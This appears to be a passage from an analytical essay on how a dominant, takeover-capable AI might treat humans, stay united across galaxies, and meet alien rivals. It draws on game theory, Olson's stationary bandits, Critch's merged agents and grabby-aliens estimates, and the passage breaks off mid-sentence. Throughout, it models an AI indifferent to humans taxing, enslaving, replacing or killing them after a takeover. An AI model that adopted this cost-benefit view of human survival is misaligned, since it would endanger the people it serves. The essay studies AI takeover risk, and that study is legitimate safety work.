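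This is a good reason to expect a dominant AI to keep valuing intelligence as a means, but a weaker reason to expect it to value intelligence for its own sake, because an AI that wants paperclips for a billion years also has a reason to become better at supervision and repair. Selection also does not always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few very clever ones.

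Heylighen argued in August 2026 that a single rigid goal is incompatible with flexible intelligence. His objection rests on his argument that no computer could evaluate every possible outcome. Animals instead rely on what he calls vicarious selectors, internal reactions that stand in for natural selection by acting before it does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These reactions often conflict, and Heylighen argues that the conflict makes animals adaptable, since fear can override hunger when a twig snaps.

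If he is right, a dominant AI would probably have many values to balance against one another, and simple examples about paperclips would be poor guides to its behaviour. But the argument may apply to how an AI thinks and not to what it ultimately wants. A company can pursue profit without calculating how every decision affects profit, because its staff follow budgets, habits and rules of thumb. An AI could similarly pursue one goal through many quick reactions, and revise those that worked badly. The argument also doesn't imply that an AI's copies would compete with one another, and an AI with a hundred values could copy all of them as exactly as an AI with one value could copy that one.

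### Competing without changing goals

Selection acts on what agents do, and agents with different goals can do the same things. A patient AI that wanted paperclips could see that making them early would slow its expansion. It could then spread exactly as Hanson's colonists do, put off making paperclips until it had secured every star it could reach, and make them for the next trillion years. During the expansion, an observer might not be able to tell it from an AI that wanted only to spread, and selection would favour neither as long as both acted alike.

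This reply to the evolutionary arguments works only if the AI is willing to wait. An AI with a discount rate of 1 percent a year would not give up paperclips today for more of them in a million years. The reply also requires competition to end eventually, or at least become less intense. If rivals kept attacking forever, the AI could never safely devote many resources to paperclips, and its final goal would have little effect on the world even if that goal never changed.

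Caring about the future can also put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that wants its successors to make paperclips has to check that they still want to, whereas an AI that is content with any successor can skip the check. If checking slowed each generation's growth by 1 percent, the AI that skipped it could grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 460 generations. The careful AI could not remove this disadvantage by copying its competitor's strategy, because it would have to give up the checks that protected its goal.

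With many competitors and thousands of generations, this could eventually favour AIs that do not care what their successors want. A dominant AI could take the time to be careful, because no outside competitor could exploit the delay. If a careless variant appeared among its own machines, destroying one in a hundred of the careless machines each generation would cancel a 1 percent advantage.

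## Whether a dominant AI would have economic reasons to keep humans

A dominant AI that wanted only paperclips might still have an economic reason to keep humans. People produce things an AI could use, and they stop if it kills them or takes everything they have. The strength of this reason depends on how much humans produce compared with what the AI could produce in their place.

### When a powerful AI would hold back

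In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses game theory to argue that even an AI indifferent to human welfare would often not take everything. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips needs zinc that humans own, and stealing it is cheaper than buying it. If human governments can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish.

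Such an AI might have equally strong rivals nearby. If it stole everything, people would move to a rival's territory and take some of their zinc production with them. An AI that cares enough about later years therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay.

Even if humans cannot leave, the AI loses by taking everything, because people who cannot keep any of the zinc they make have no reason to make more. A patient AI therefore taxes them but lets them keep enough to make work worthwhile.

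Finally, the AI might get only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Humans can then protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, which Thompson calls trading on credit.

| Situation | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
|---|---|---|
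| Humans can flee to a rival AI | Skims, and humans stay | Steals everything, and some humans flee |
| Humans cannot flee | Taxes them every year | Steals everything, then takes whatever they still produce |
| The AI has one chance to take | Pays in advance for zinc | Ignores humans, who live at subsistence level |

Humans' bargaining position worsens from each case to the next in Thompson's model. He writes that their welfare does too, but their payoffs do not always fall. With a patient AI, humans get the same payoff from skimming as from taxation, and they get their highest payoff from both honest trade and trade on credit. With an impatient AI, they do worse when they cannot flee, but he ranks living at subsistence level above losing everything to theft.

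Trading on credit also requires that humans can refuse to work, and an AI stronger than every government could presumably force them to. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and care for them if this increased what it could extract from them. It would have no such reason to look after anyone who could not work.

Humans cannot flee from a dominant AI to a rival, and the AI can take from them year after year. The closest case is therefore the one in which the AI taxes humans who have nowhere to go.

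### Roving and stationary bandits

Thompson takes this case from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) asks why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to roving bandits who robbed them and left. Olson answers that a roving bandit gains nothing by leaving his victims anything, since the next bandit will take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can collect far more over the years by taking only part of what people produce.

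Olson calls such a ruler's stake in the country an encompassing interest. If the ruler takes a third of all output, he also gets a third of any increase, so it pays him to spend on roads or public order as long as each extra dollar raises output by at least three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that hunts elk.

The rancher comparison also shows how little this interest promises. A ruler of this kind sets whatever tax brings in the most revenue. For example, suppose that output is 900 units without taxes and falls as taxes rise, according to the formula 900 × (1 − tax rate)²:

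| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 20% | 576 | 115 | 461 |
| 33⅓% | 400 | 133 | 267 |
| 50% | 225 | 113 | 113 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler chooses a third, although a tax of 20 percent would cost him only 18 units and leave everyone else with 194 more.

Olson's ruler also has to expect to stay in power. A ruler who thinks only about the coming year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield that year, so he behaves like a roving bandit. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it doesn't age and most of its existence lies ahead of it. A long life gives an AI more future to care about, but how much it cares depends on its discount rate. Thompson also warns that trying to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could backfire, since a powerful AI with such goals would have more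 reason to plunder.

Even a patient ruler may have trouble getting people to invest. Olson notes that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise not to seize property, because an autocrat can overrule any judge. Thompson suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, if this made humans produce enough extra zinc.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats such rulers as profit maximisers, which does not describe Stalin or Mao. An AI that maximises a utility function may fit Olson's theory better than they did. But it would be maximising paperclips or computation rather than profit, and human output would matter to it only as a means to that.

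### The condition for sparing humans

In Thompson's model, a monopolist AI taxes humans instead of stealing everything if

discount factor × (first year's loot − yearly takings afterwards) ≥ first year's loot − yearly tax

Suppose the AI could either steal 100 units this year and 10 in each later year, or collect a tax of 40 units every year. It should tax if its annual discount factor is at least 60/90, or two-thirds, which corresponds to a discount rate of at most 50 percent a year. An AI could be extremely impatient by human standards and still meet this condition.

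The result depends on the assumption that an AI that steals everything will get little afterwards. This makes sense for a human warlord, who cannot farm a province without farmers, but an AI might be able to put its own machines on the land. If the machines produced 50 units a year, the AI would get the first year's loot and more than the tax in every later year, so no amount of patience would give it a reason to keep humans.

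A more general condition takes this into account. Suppose humans produce Y each year and the AI takes a share s of it. If it seized everything instead, it would gain K once, from their property and materials, and could then use their land and energy to produce P every year. With a discount rate of r, a permanent yearly income is worth that income divided by r. The AI does better by sparing humans if

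sY ÷ r > K + P ÷ r

Multiplying both sides by r gives

**sY > P + rK**

The yearly tax has to exceed what the AI could produce with the same land and energy plus the yearly return on what it could seize. Thompson's condition is the same apart from a small difference in timing, but he assumes that P is smaller than the tax.

Suppose humans produce 100 units a year, the AI takes 40 percent, seizing everything would bring in 300 units, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The seized property would then return 15 units a year.

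| What the AI could produce in humans' place (P) | P + rK | Yearly tax (sY) | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 | Keep taxing humans |
| 10 | 25 | 40 | Keep taxing humans |
| 25 | 40 | 40 | No difference |
| 100 | 115 | 40 | Replace them |
| 1,000 | 1,015 | 40 | Replace them |

If P starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, humans stop being worth keeping after about 46 years. A perfectly patient AI, with a discount rate close to zero, would ignore the return on seized property and keep humans until P reached 40. That takes about 53 years, only seven years longer.

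Greater human productivity would also help for a while. If better tools doubled human output to 200 units, the tax would rise to 80 and humans would be worth keeping for about 60 years. For humans to be worth keeping for millions of years, their output would have to keep up with the AI's. Since the total supply of energy cannot keep growing at a steady rate for long, this would eventually depend on whether humans used each joule as well as the AI's other equipment did. They probably wouldn't, because human bodies are unlikely to be the best possible equipment for making paperclips.

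As a human precedent, Olson says that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. This would be true however patient the captors were.

The condition could still hold for some humans. An AI might replace people on fertile land while taxing those in places it had no other use for, or keep a few whose work was unusually valuable. The condition could also hold if the AI wanted something only humans could provide, such as information about how evolved minds behave. But such an AI might need only a few people, and only until it had learned enough.

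Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He suggests that humans might pay it to reduce the harm it causes, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they could be desperate to pay and still have nothing the AI wants.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Thompson gives a reason why a superior AI might still use human labour. Even if it were better than humans at everything, it might do better to design spacecraft and let humans make the zinc. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century.

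For example, suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 50 loaves of bread, while a person can make 1 board or 5 loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 boards for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a board. If the person bakes 5 loaves and trades them for 5 of the AI's boards, both are better off. She gets five times as many boards as she could have made in that hour, and the AI gives up 5 boards for the loaves instead of the 10 it would have given up to bake them itself.

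This example leaves out what it takes to keep the person alive. Suppose that a field can grow enough food to feed one person for a year, and that the AI could do the person's work for that year with $100 of computing. The AI will pay her at most $100. If it could earn $1,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels, nobody will rent the field to a farmer for less, and the year's food grown there will cost at least $1,000. She and the AI would still both gain from trading, but her wages would not buy enough food to live on.

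If she owned the field, she could live on the food it produced or on the rent. In such an economy, people's property would protect them better than their labour. But a dominant AI could take the field. If it left the field to her, it would give up $1,000 a year to save at most $100.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Ricardo's principle assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. The principle did not protect horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth the hay it ate. It also did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

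Economists who study wages after AGI disagree about how bad the outcome would be, even if AI respects property. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo is still fairly optimistic about the level of wages, and says in a Fortune article (2026) that average wages would be higher than before if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. In the field example, the opposite happens because land is scarce too.

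Optimists also expect scarce computing to leave work for people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that a limited supply of chips would reserve AIs for their most valuable tasks, so humans might keep many of today's jobs and be well paid for them. The essay replies that AIs would also do better work, and few people would choose a human surgeon over a better artificial one. *AGI will not make labor worthless* expects humans not to be displaced as horses were, because humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, but concedes that this is not a mathematical deduction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimate that wages have a 33 percent chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 percent chance within a century.

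These forecasts concern markets with many owners. Under a dominant AI, even the optimistic ones offer limited reassurance, because they depend on computing staying scarce and humans staying hard to imitate, and neither condition seems likely to last for a million years.

### How little it would cost to spare the Earth

If humans are unlikely to remain useful, their survival may depend on how much it would cost the AI to keep them. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. The Earth is a disc of radius R as seen from the sun, at a distance d, so its share of the sunlight is

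πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m ÷ 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would not bother to take it.

Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's share is of the sun's light. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it; he would have to want to. An AI with no interest in humans would do slightly better by using Earth's sunlight itself, so it would take it. Humans could not trade for the sunlight either, unless they offered something the AI could not get elsewhere with fewer resources. Even if Arnault gave $77 to one randomly chosen cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

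Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI would be content with part of the sun's output. If training gave it a jumble of a hundred desires, it could probably satisfy at least one of them a little better with more energy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI could use the Earth as well as the rest of space. Soares adds that humans might be dangerous to leave alone, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. This is a weak reason for a dominant AI to remove humans, because it would already be monitoring its territory for threats, and assigning several AI guards to each person would use a negligible part of its resources.

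For an AI that wants to spread through the universe, the sunlight matters much less than the delay from keeping humans alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says the AI's factories might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, but it could still keep people alive in a shelter. He expects keeping them physically alive to delay its expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, which fits Ord's figure that the expansion of space puts about one reachable galaxy in five billion out of range each year. The AI would lose more if it also preserved the Earth's environment, though probably still less than a billionth. If it kept humans only as uploads, it might lose about a trillionth.

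Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both expect that an AI that gives humans no weight and has no outside reason to spare them would kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks the deaths would probably be a side effect of its industry. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans, which would be enough for a patient AI to spare them. If it valued human survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve, and sparing humans reduced those other achievements by a billionth, it would gain a thousand times the value it gave up.

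An impatient AI would need to care much more about human survival to accept a delay. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, delaying everything by a month reduces its total value by about 0.08 percent, so an AI that valued human survival at a millionth of that total would not wait.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that it is quite plausible an AI would care slightly about humans. Humanity would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on protecting weaker creatures, and on many other causes that don't benefit it. Humans are the only example so far of minds this intelligent, and they care at least this much. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs won't, especially since developers train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well.

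Christiano and Yudkowsky both think an AI's desires would probably be a jumble, but they draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI would always have some desire that more energy could help satisfy. Christiano thinks the jumble may well include a little concern for existing creatures, which would be enough because sparing them would mean giving up so little sunlight. Both could be right, since an AI could take nearly all of the sunlight because of one desire and leave the Earth's share because of another.

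Soares mainly replies that an AI could care about something like humans in many ways, most of which would not keep actual humans alive and well. An AI might prefer to replace people with creatures it liked better, as breeders have replaced wolves with lapdogs. It might also grant people's wishes in ways that ruined them. Christiano answers that someone who sincerely wants to help creatures, and sees that they hate the proposed help, will normally try something else.

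They disagree about which forms of concern are likely. The one example, human kindness, cannot settle this because people have protected some species at considerable expense and driven others to extinction without noticing.

An AI could also spare humans because it expected to meet aliens who might give it something in return. Soares considers this possible but points out that the AI could instead kill people after scanning their brains, then sell the scans. Human survival would then depend on the aliens' generosity rather than on anything humans had to offer.

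Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or were racing one another. The chance that a slight reason exists and is enough is therefore about 70 percent. He also considers AIs that care more about humans, AIs that kill people while taking over, and AIs that want people dead. Overall, he estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction after an AI takeover and expects about half of the people then alive to die.

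Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on his 85 percent estimate that AIs would care at least a little. A commenter who found the reasoning sensible put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 12.5 percent instead lowers the chance that AIs have a slight reason to keep humans alive, and that this reason is enough, from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. Some of the dangers Greenblatt describes would be smaller under an AI that already ruled alone, since it would have no competitors to race and little need to kill people to secure its power.

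### Surviving without control

Even if humans survived, they might never govern themselves again. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely result of building AGI soon. It predicts that AIs would care about humanity about as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to destroy such a civilisation if saving it were safe and took few resources. Humans could then live very well, but on a tiny share of the universe's resources, and could never become as capable as the AIs in charge.

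In Thompson's model, humans are safe as long as they are useful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that being useless has an advantage. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people profit from them, and an advanced AI would have no similar reason to exploit humans. An AI that had no use for humans but cared slightly about them might therefore treat them better than Olson's rancher treats his cattle.

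A tiny share could still be enormous by present standards. A billionth of the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes is about four galaxies, with hundreds of billions of stars. But an AI that wanted only to keep people alive could give them almost nothing else. MIRI's essay puts the power needed to run all human bodies at 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

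An AI might keep humans alive but refuse them equal power across a very wide range of concern for them. Keeping them alive might take a billionth of a patient AI's resources, while equal power might take half. This difference suggests that the outcome requires a less delicate balance than one commenter claimed. The commenter objected that an AI that cared a little less would let humans die out, and one that cared a little more would share power with them.

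How long humans survived would then depend on how long the AI cared about them, and without any power of their own, they could do little to make it keep caring.

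## Whether a single AI would stay united, and what happens if it meets rivals

The arguments so far treat a dominant AI as one agent with one set of preferences. But it would run as many copies and subagents, which would end up thousands or millions of light years apart if it expanded through space. Game theory can help predict when these parts would cooperate and when they would fight. It also applies to an AI that meets another civilisation's AI.

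### When copies come into conflict

Two exact copies of an AI may want different things if each one's goal is about itself. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible for itself, its copy wants them for the copy, so each wants the paperclips that the other has. If the AI just wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, its copy wants the same thing, and neither minds which of them makes the paperclips.

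The difference is clear if two copies each have to decide whether to share their energy or hoard it:

| Choices | First copy's paperclips | Second copy's paperclips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First hoards, second shares | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both hoard | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If each copy wants paperclips for itself, hoarding is better whatever the other does. It brings 5 instead of 3 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other hoards. So both hoard and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by sharing. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. If each copy cares only about the total, sharing is always better, because the total is 6 instead of 5 if the other shares, and 5 instead of 2 if the other hoards, so the dilemma disappears even though the energy and the machines are the same.

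Error correction can't prevent this kind of conflict, because even perfect copies of a selfish AI are rivals. Such an AI could avoid the problem by building helpers whose only goal is to get paperclips for the original machine.

Copies that share a goal about the world could still get in one another's way. Two might fly to the same star because each believed the other was going elsewhere. But they would have no reason to lie to each other, so a convention or an exchange of information would solve the problem. A more serious danger is that they might stop sharing the goal. For example, after an ontological crisis, copies in different places might translate the old goal into new concepts differently.

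### Command at the speed of light

In Wiblin and Harris's *Where are the aliens?* (2018), Sandberg points out that all humans are now within a seventh of a second of one another. He expects our descendants to become "dispersed so much that you can't coordinate", and suggests working out before that happens what should be true for all of them.

The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so an order sent from one edge would take about 100,000 years to reach the other, and a reply would take just as long. A reply from Andromeda would arrive about five million years after the question was sent. With such delays, a central ruler could only send standing rules to distant regions and leave decisions to local agents.

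This would be a minor problem for copies that share a goal. A copy in Andromeda would not need orders, because it could use its own goal to work out what a copy in the Milky Way would want. The copies would lose some efficiency by repeating each other's research and acting on outdated information.

Supervision would suffer much more. A report from Andromeda would be 2.5 million years old when it arrived. If each copy's goals had a one-in-a-million chance of changing every year, the sender would have only an 8 percent chance of still having the same goals by then. If the yearly chance were one in a billion, the sender would have a 99.75 percent chance of keeping its goals.

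Even very stable copies of an AI would sometimes change if there were enough of them. Suppose an AI had settled the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, and the goals governing each galaxy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing each year. A change would then happen somewhere about every 240 years on average. Copies in other galaxies would usually not find out for millions of years, so the changed copies would have plenty of time to prepare for their response.

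### Cooperation by threat

Copies with conflicting goals could still cooperate if each had something to lose. Suppose two selfish copies face the choice between sharing and hoarding again and again. Each shares until the other hoards, and then hoards forever. Let δ be the discount factor per round. Sharing forever brings 3 paperclips a round. Hoarding brings 5 once and then 1 a round, because the other copy retaliates. Sharing is at least as good if

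3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, so a copy should keep sharing if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

On Earth, where rounds could last less than a second, almost any agent would meet this condition. Between galaxies, a copy that hoarded could enjoy the benefit until news of it had reached the other side and the retaliation had come back. If one round is a five-million-year exchange of signals with Andromeda, a yearly discount rate of 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001 percent, gives

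δ = e^(−0.000001 × 5,000,000) = e^(−5) ≈ 0.007

and the threat has almost no effect. A rate of 10⁻⁸ gives a δ of 0.95, and cooperation is easily worthwhile. The highest discount rate at which the threat works falls in proportion to the distance:

| Where the two copies are | Distance in light years | Length of one round | Highest yearly discount rate for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring stars | 5 | 10 years | 7% |
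| Opposite edges of the Milky Way | 100,000 | 200,000 years | 0.00035% |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | 0.000014% |
| Separate groups of galaxies | 100 million | 200 million years | 0.00000035% |

Any yearly risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as discounting. If each round carried a 1 percent chance that one copy would wrongly conclude that the other had hoarded, permanent retaliation would begin after an average of 100 rounds.

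Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two copies could also hoard forever, since neither gains by being the only one to share. Or they could settle into an unequal arrangement in which the first copy hoards every third round and the second always shares. The first would then average 3.67 paperclips a round and the second only 2. The second would accept this if it were patient enough, because it would get only 1 a round if cooperation ended.

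All these patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither copy can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. According to a result called the folk theorem, almost any pattern that gives each player more on average than it could secure on its own can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Game theory therefore rules out far fewer outcomes for patient players than for impatient ones. We can't predict from game theory alone whether two patient AIs would share equally, exploit one another or remain hostile. That could depend on conventions, their history, or which of them made a credible demand first.

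The argument also assumes that neither player knows which round will be the last. In the standard theory of cosmology, separate groups of galaxies will eventually lose contact, and two AIs in different groups could calculate when. In the last exchange, neither would fear retaliation, so both would hoard. Knowing this, they would have no reason to share in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, back to the first. The threat of retaliation might therefore never get perfectly selfish and rational AIs in different groups to cooperate, although a little uncertainty about each other's motives could change this.

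### Merging into one agent

Two AIs with different goals could avoid both war and endless retaliation by building a single successor to serve them both, or by rewriting themselves as one agent. They would presumably want the merged agent to be efficient, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the two parties have the same beliefs, an efficient merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed:

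w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

The weights, which add up to 1, show how much priority each party has. For example, suppose an AI that wants paperclips merges with one that wants digits of pi, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new agent has 100 stars to use. If each party's utility is the square root of the number of stars used for its goal, the new agent devotes 69 stars to paperclips and 31 to pi. If utility is proportional to the number of stars, it devotes all 100 to paperclips. Parties with proportional utility could instead agree on equal weights and a fixed division, or on a lottery for the whole amount.

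The parties will often have different beliefs, however. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an efficient merged agent then has to change its priorities over time. It judges how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and gives the party this much weight:

current priority = starting weight × probability the party gave to everything the agent has since observed

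Priority therefore shifts to whichever party predicts the agent's observations better. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Both prefer this plan, but no robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities would follow it.

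The proof combines the two parties' views into a single imaginary problem with a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts; if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. An agent that plans well here treats each observation as evidence about the coin. When the cake looks red, it becomes 90 percent confident of heads and favours Alice accordingly. Critch shows that the efficient plans for the real problem are exactly the best plans for the imaginary one.

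For a dominant AI formed by bargaining, this means that a compromise between two goals might not last. Suppose two parties start with equal weight, and the merged AI observes a series of events that each have a 51 percent chance of happening. One party had expected 51 percent and the other 50 percent. After 10,000 observations, the more accurate party would typically have about seven times the weight of the other. After 50,000, it would have about 22,000 times the weight. If utility were the square root of resources, the merged AI would then devote about one part in 500 million of its resources to the other party's goal. An AI that existed for a million years would make far more than 50,000 observations.

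The losing party would have agreed to this in advance, because it expected its own predictions to come true. Critch compares the merged agent to a device for settling bets. The result applies only to disagreements that remain after the bargaining, since he assumes each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Two superintelligences that had exchanged all their evidence might disagree about very little, and the priority each received would then hardly change. If humans were one of the parties and an AI predicted events better than they did, the humans' priority would shrink over time unless they adopted its predictions before making the agreement.

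Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a plan that serves only the first party is efficient, but the second party would never accept it. The weights each party would accept depend on what it could get without an agreement, so an AI that could win a war would demand a higher weight. Each would also have reason to exaggerate its strength. To predict the goals of a dominant AI formed this way, an observer would have to know the parties' original goals, bargaining positions and beliefs.

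### When an expanding AI would meet another civilisation

An AI might also face rivals from another planet. Naudé (2022) suggests in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that any intelligent aliens we encounter will most probably be AIs.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when such a meeting would happen. Its model has three inputs and describes "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

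One input is how strongly the chance of advanced life increases with time. In the "hard steps" model, life must pass through several steps that are each very unlikely within a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth would be a million times more likely to produce advanced life.

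To estimate *n*, Hanson and colleagues use the theory's prediction that the hard steps on Earth should, on average, divide its habitable lifetime of about 5.4 billion years into equal parts. Life seems to have appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5 steps. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests 3.9. They use a middle estimate of 6 and consider values from 3 to 12 plausible.

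Another input is the date of our own existence. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity could soon give rise to a grabby civilisation, and that our date is typical of when such civilisations begin. They estimate the third input, the speed of expansion, from the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. In the model, grabby civilisations already control a large part of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see their regions as shapes much larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few civilisations see them before they arrive. Speeds below about a third of light speed are therefore hard to reconcile with our seeing no such regions.

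The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the sun, some of them around 2,000 times longer. If planets around these stars are suitable for life, the hard-steps formula implies that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space as ours did.

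They estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They give detailed figures for two versions of the model:

| Chance that our descendants have met aliens | *n* = 6, expansion at half the speed of light | *n* = 12, expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Within 19 million years | Within 6 million years |
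| 25% | Within 490 million years | Within 190 million years |
| 75% | Within 2.2 billion years | Within 880 million years |

Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, even 30 million galaxies would occupy less than a thousandth of the volume of the affectable universe. Neighbours would therefore limit a dominant AI's territory far more than the expansion of space would.

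### How reliable the estimate is

Critics have questioned each part of this argument. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the model is needed to explain why humans appeared so late in the Earth's habitable lifetime. The Earth may have been suitable for humans only in a short recent period, in which case our late arrival is weak evidence of how unlikely the earlier steps were. The paper proposes a testable alternative in which the evolution of something like humans was more predictable, but does not claim to disprove the hard-steps model. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias objected that one could argue for anything from no hard steps to dozens.

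Humanity may also not be early. About three-quarters of stars are M-dwarfs, small stars that burn for far longer than the sun. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that M-dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us. If so, most of the later civilisations that make us look early would never exist, and no deadline would be needed to explain their absence. Hanson and colleagues reply that such arguments usually assume that life has to develop much as it did on Earth. They also calculate that with *n* = 6, we would be among the earliest 11 percent of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But that is only mildly surprising, and it is much weaker evidence for a deadline than being among the earliest 1 percent.

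Another dispute is whether we should expect to be typical at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, finds that Hanson and colleagues implicitly rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if they were chosen at random from some group. Cook repeats the analysis with other rules, including one that favours theories in which more observers exist. In an online discussion of the paper, he says the deadline effect is present but weak in a simple model.

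There may also be more alien civilisations than we can see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a rational AI would expand quietly, with small probes and little visible industry. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years, with a kinetic energy of only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. If expansion is quiet, the lack of visible alien regions no longer shows that aliens expand fast. Ivliev still thinks that no old civilisation with this ability arose close enough to reach us, since even quiet probes should have left traces nearby. But Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that astronomers have barely begun to search for such traces systematically. They calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed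 of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

The model's estimate of when a meeting would happen is therefore much less certain than its logic. If advanced life is extremely rare, a dominant AI might never meet another civilisation. If civilisations are as common as Hanson and colleagues estimate, it would probably have hundreds of millions of years before meeting one, plenty of time to settle thousands of galaxies.

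### Hostile probes

An AI that feared future rivals could try to destroy them before they became dangerous. It could send self-copying probes to every planetary system to kill any civilisation that appeared there. Sandberg and Armstrong apply game theory to this possibility in *Hunters in the dark*, which Sandberg discusses with Wiblin and Harris. A similar idea is the "dark forest", a universe in which every civilisation hides and strikes first because it cannot trust the others. Naudé notes that in such a universe, an alien AI would be a further threat to human existence.

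Whether sending such probes makes sense depends on a comparison of risks. They are worthwhile for an AI that cares only about its own survival if

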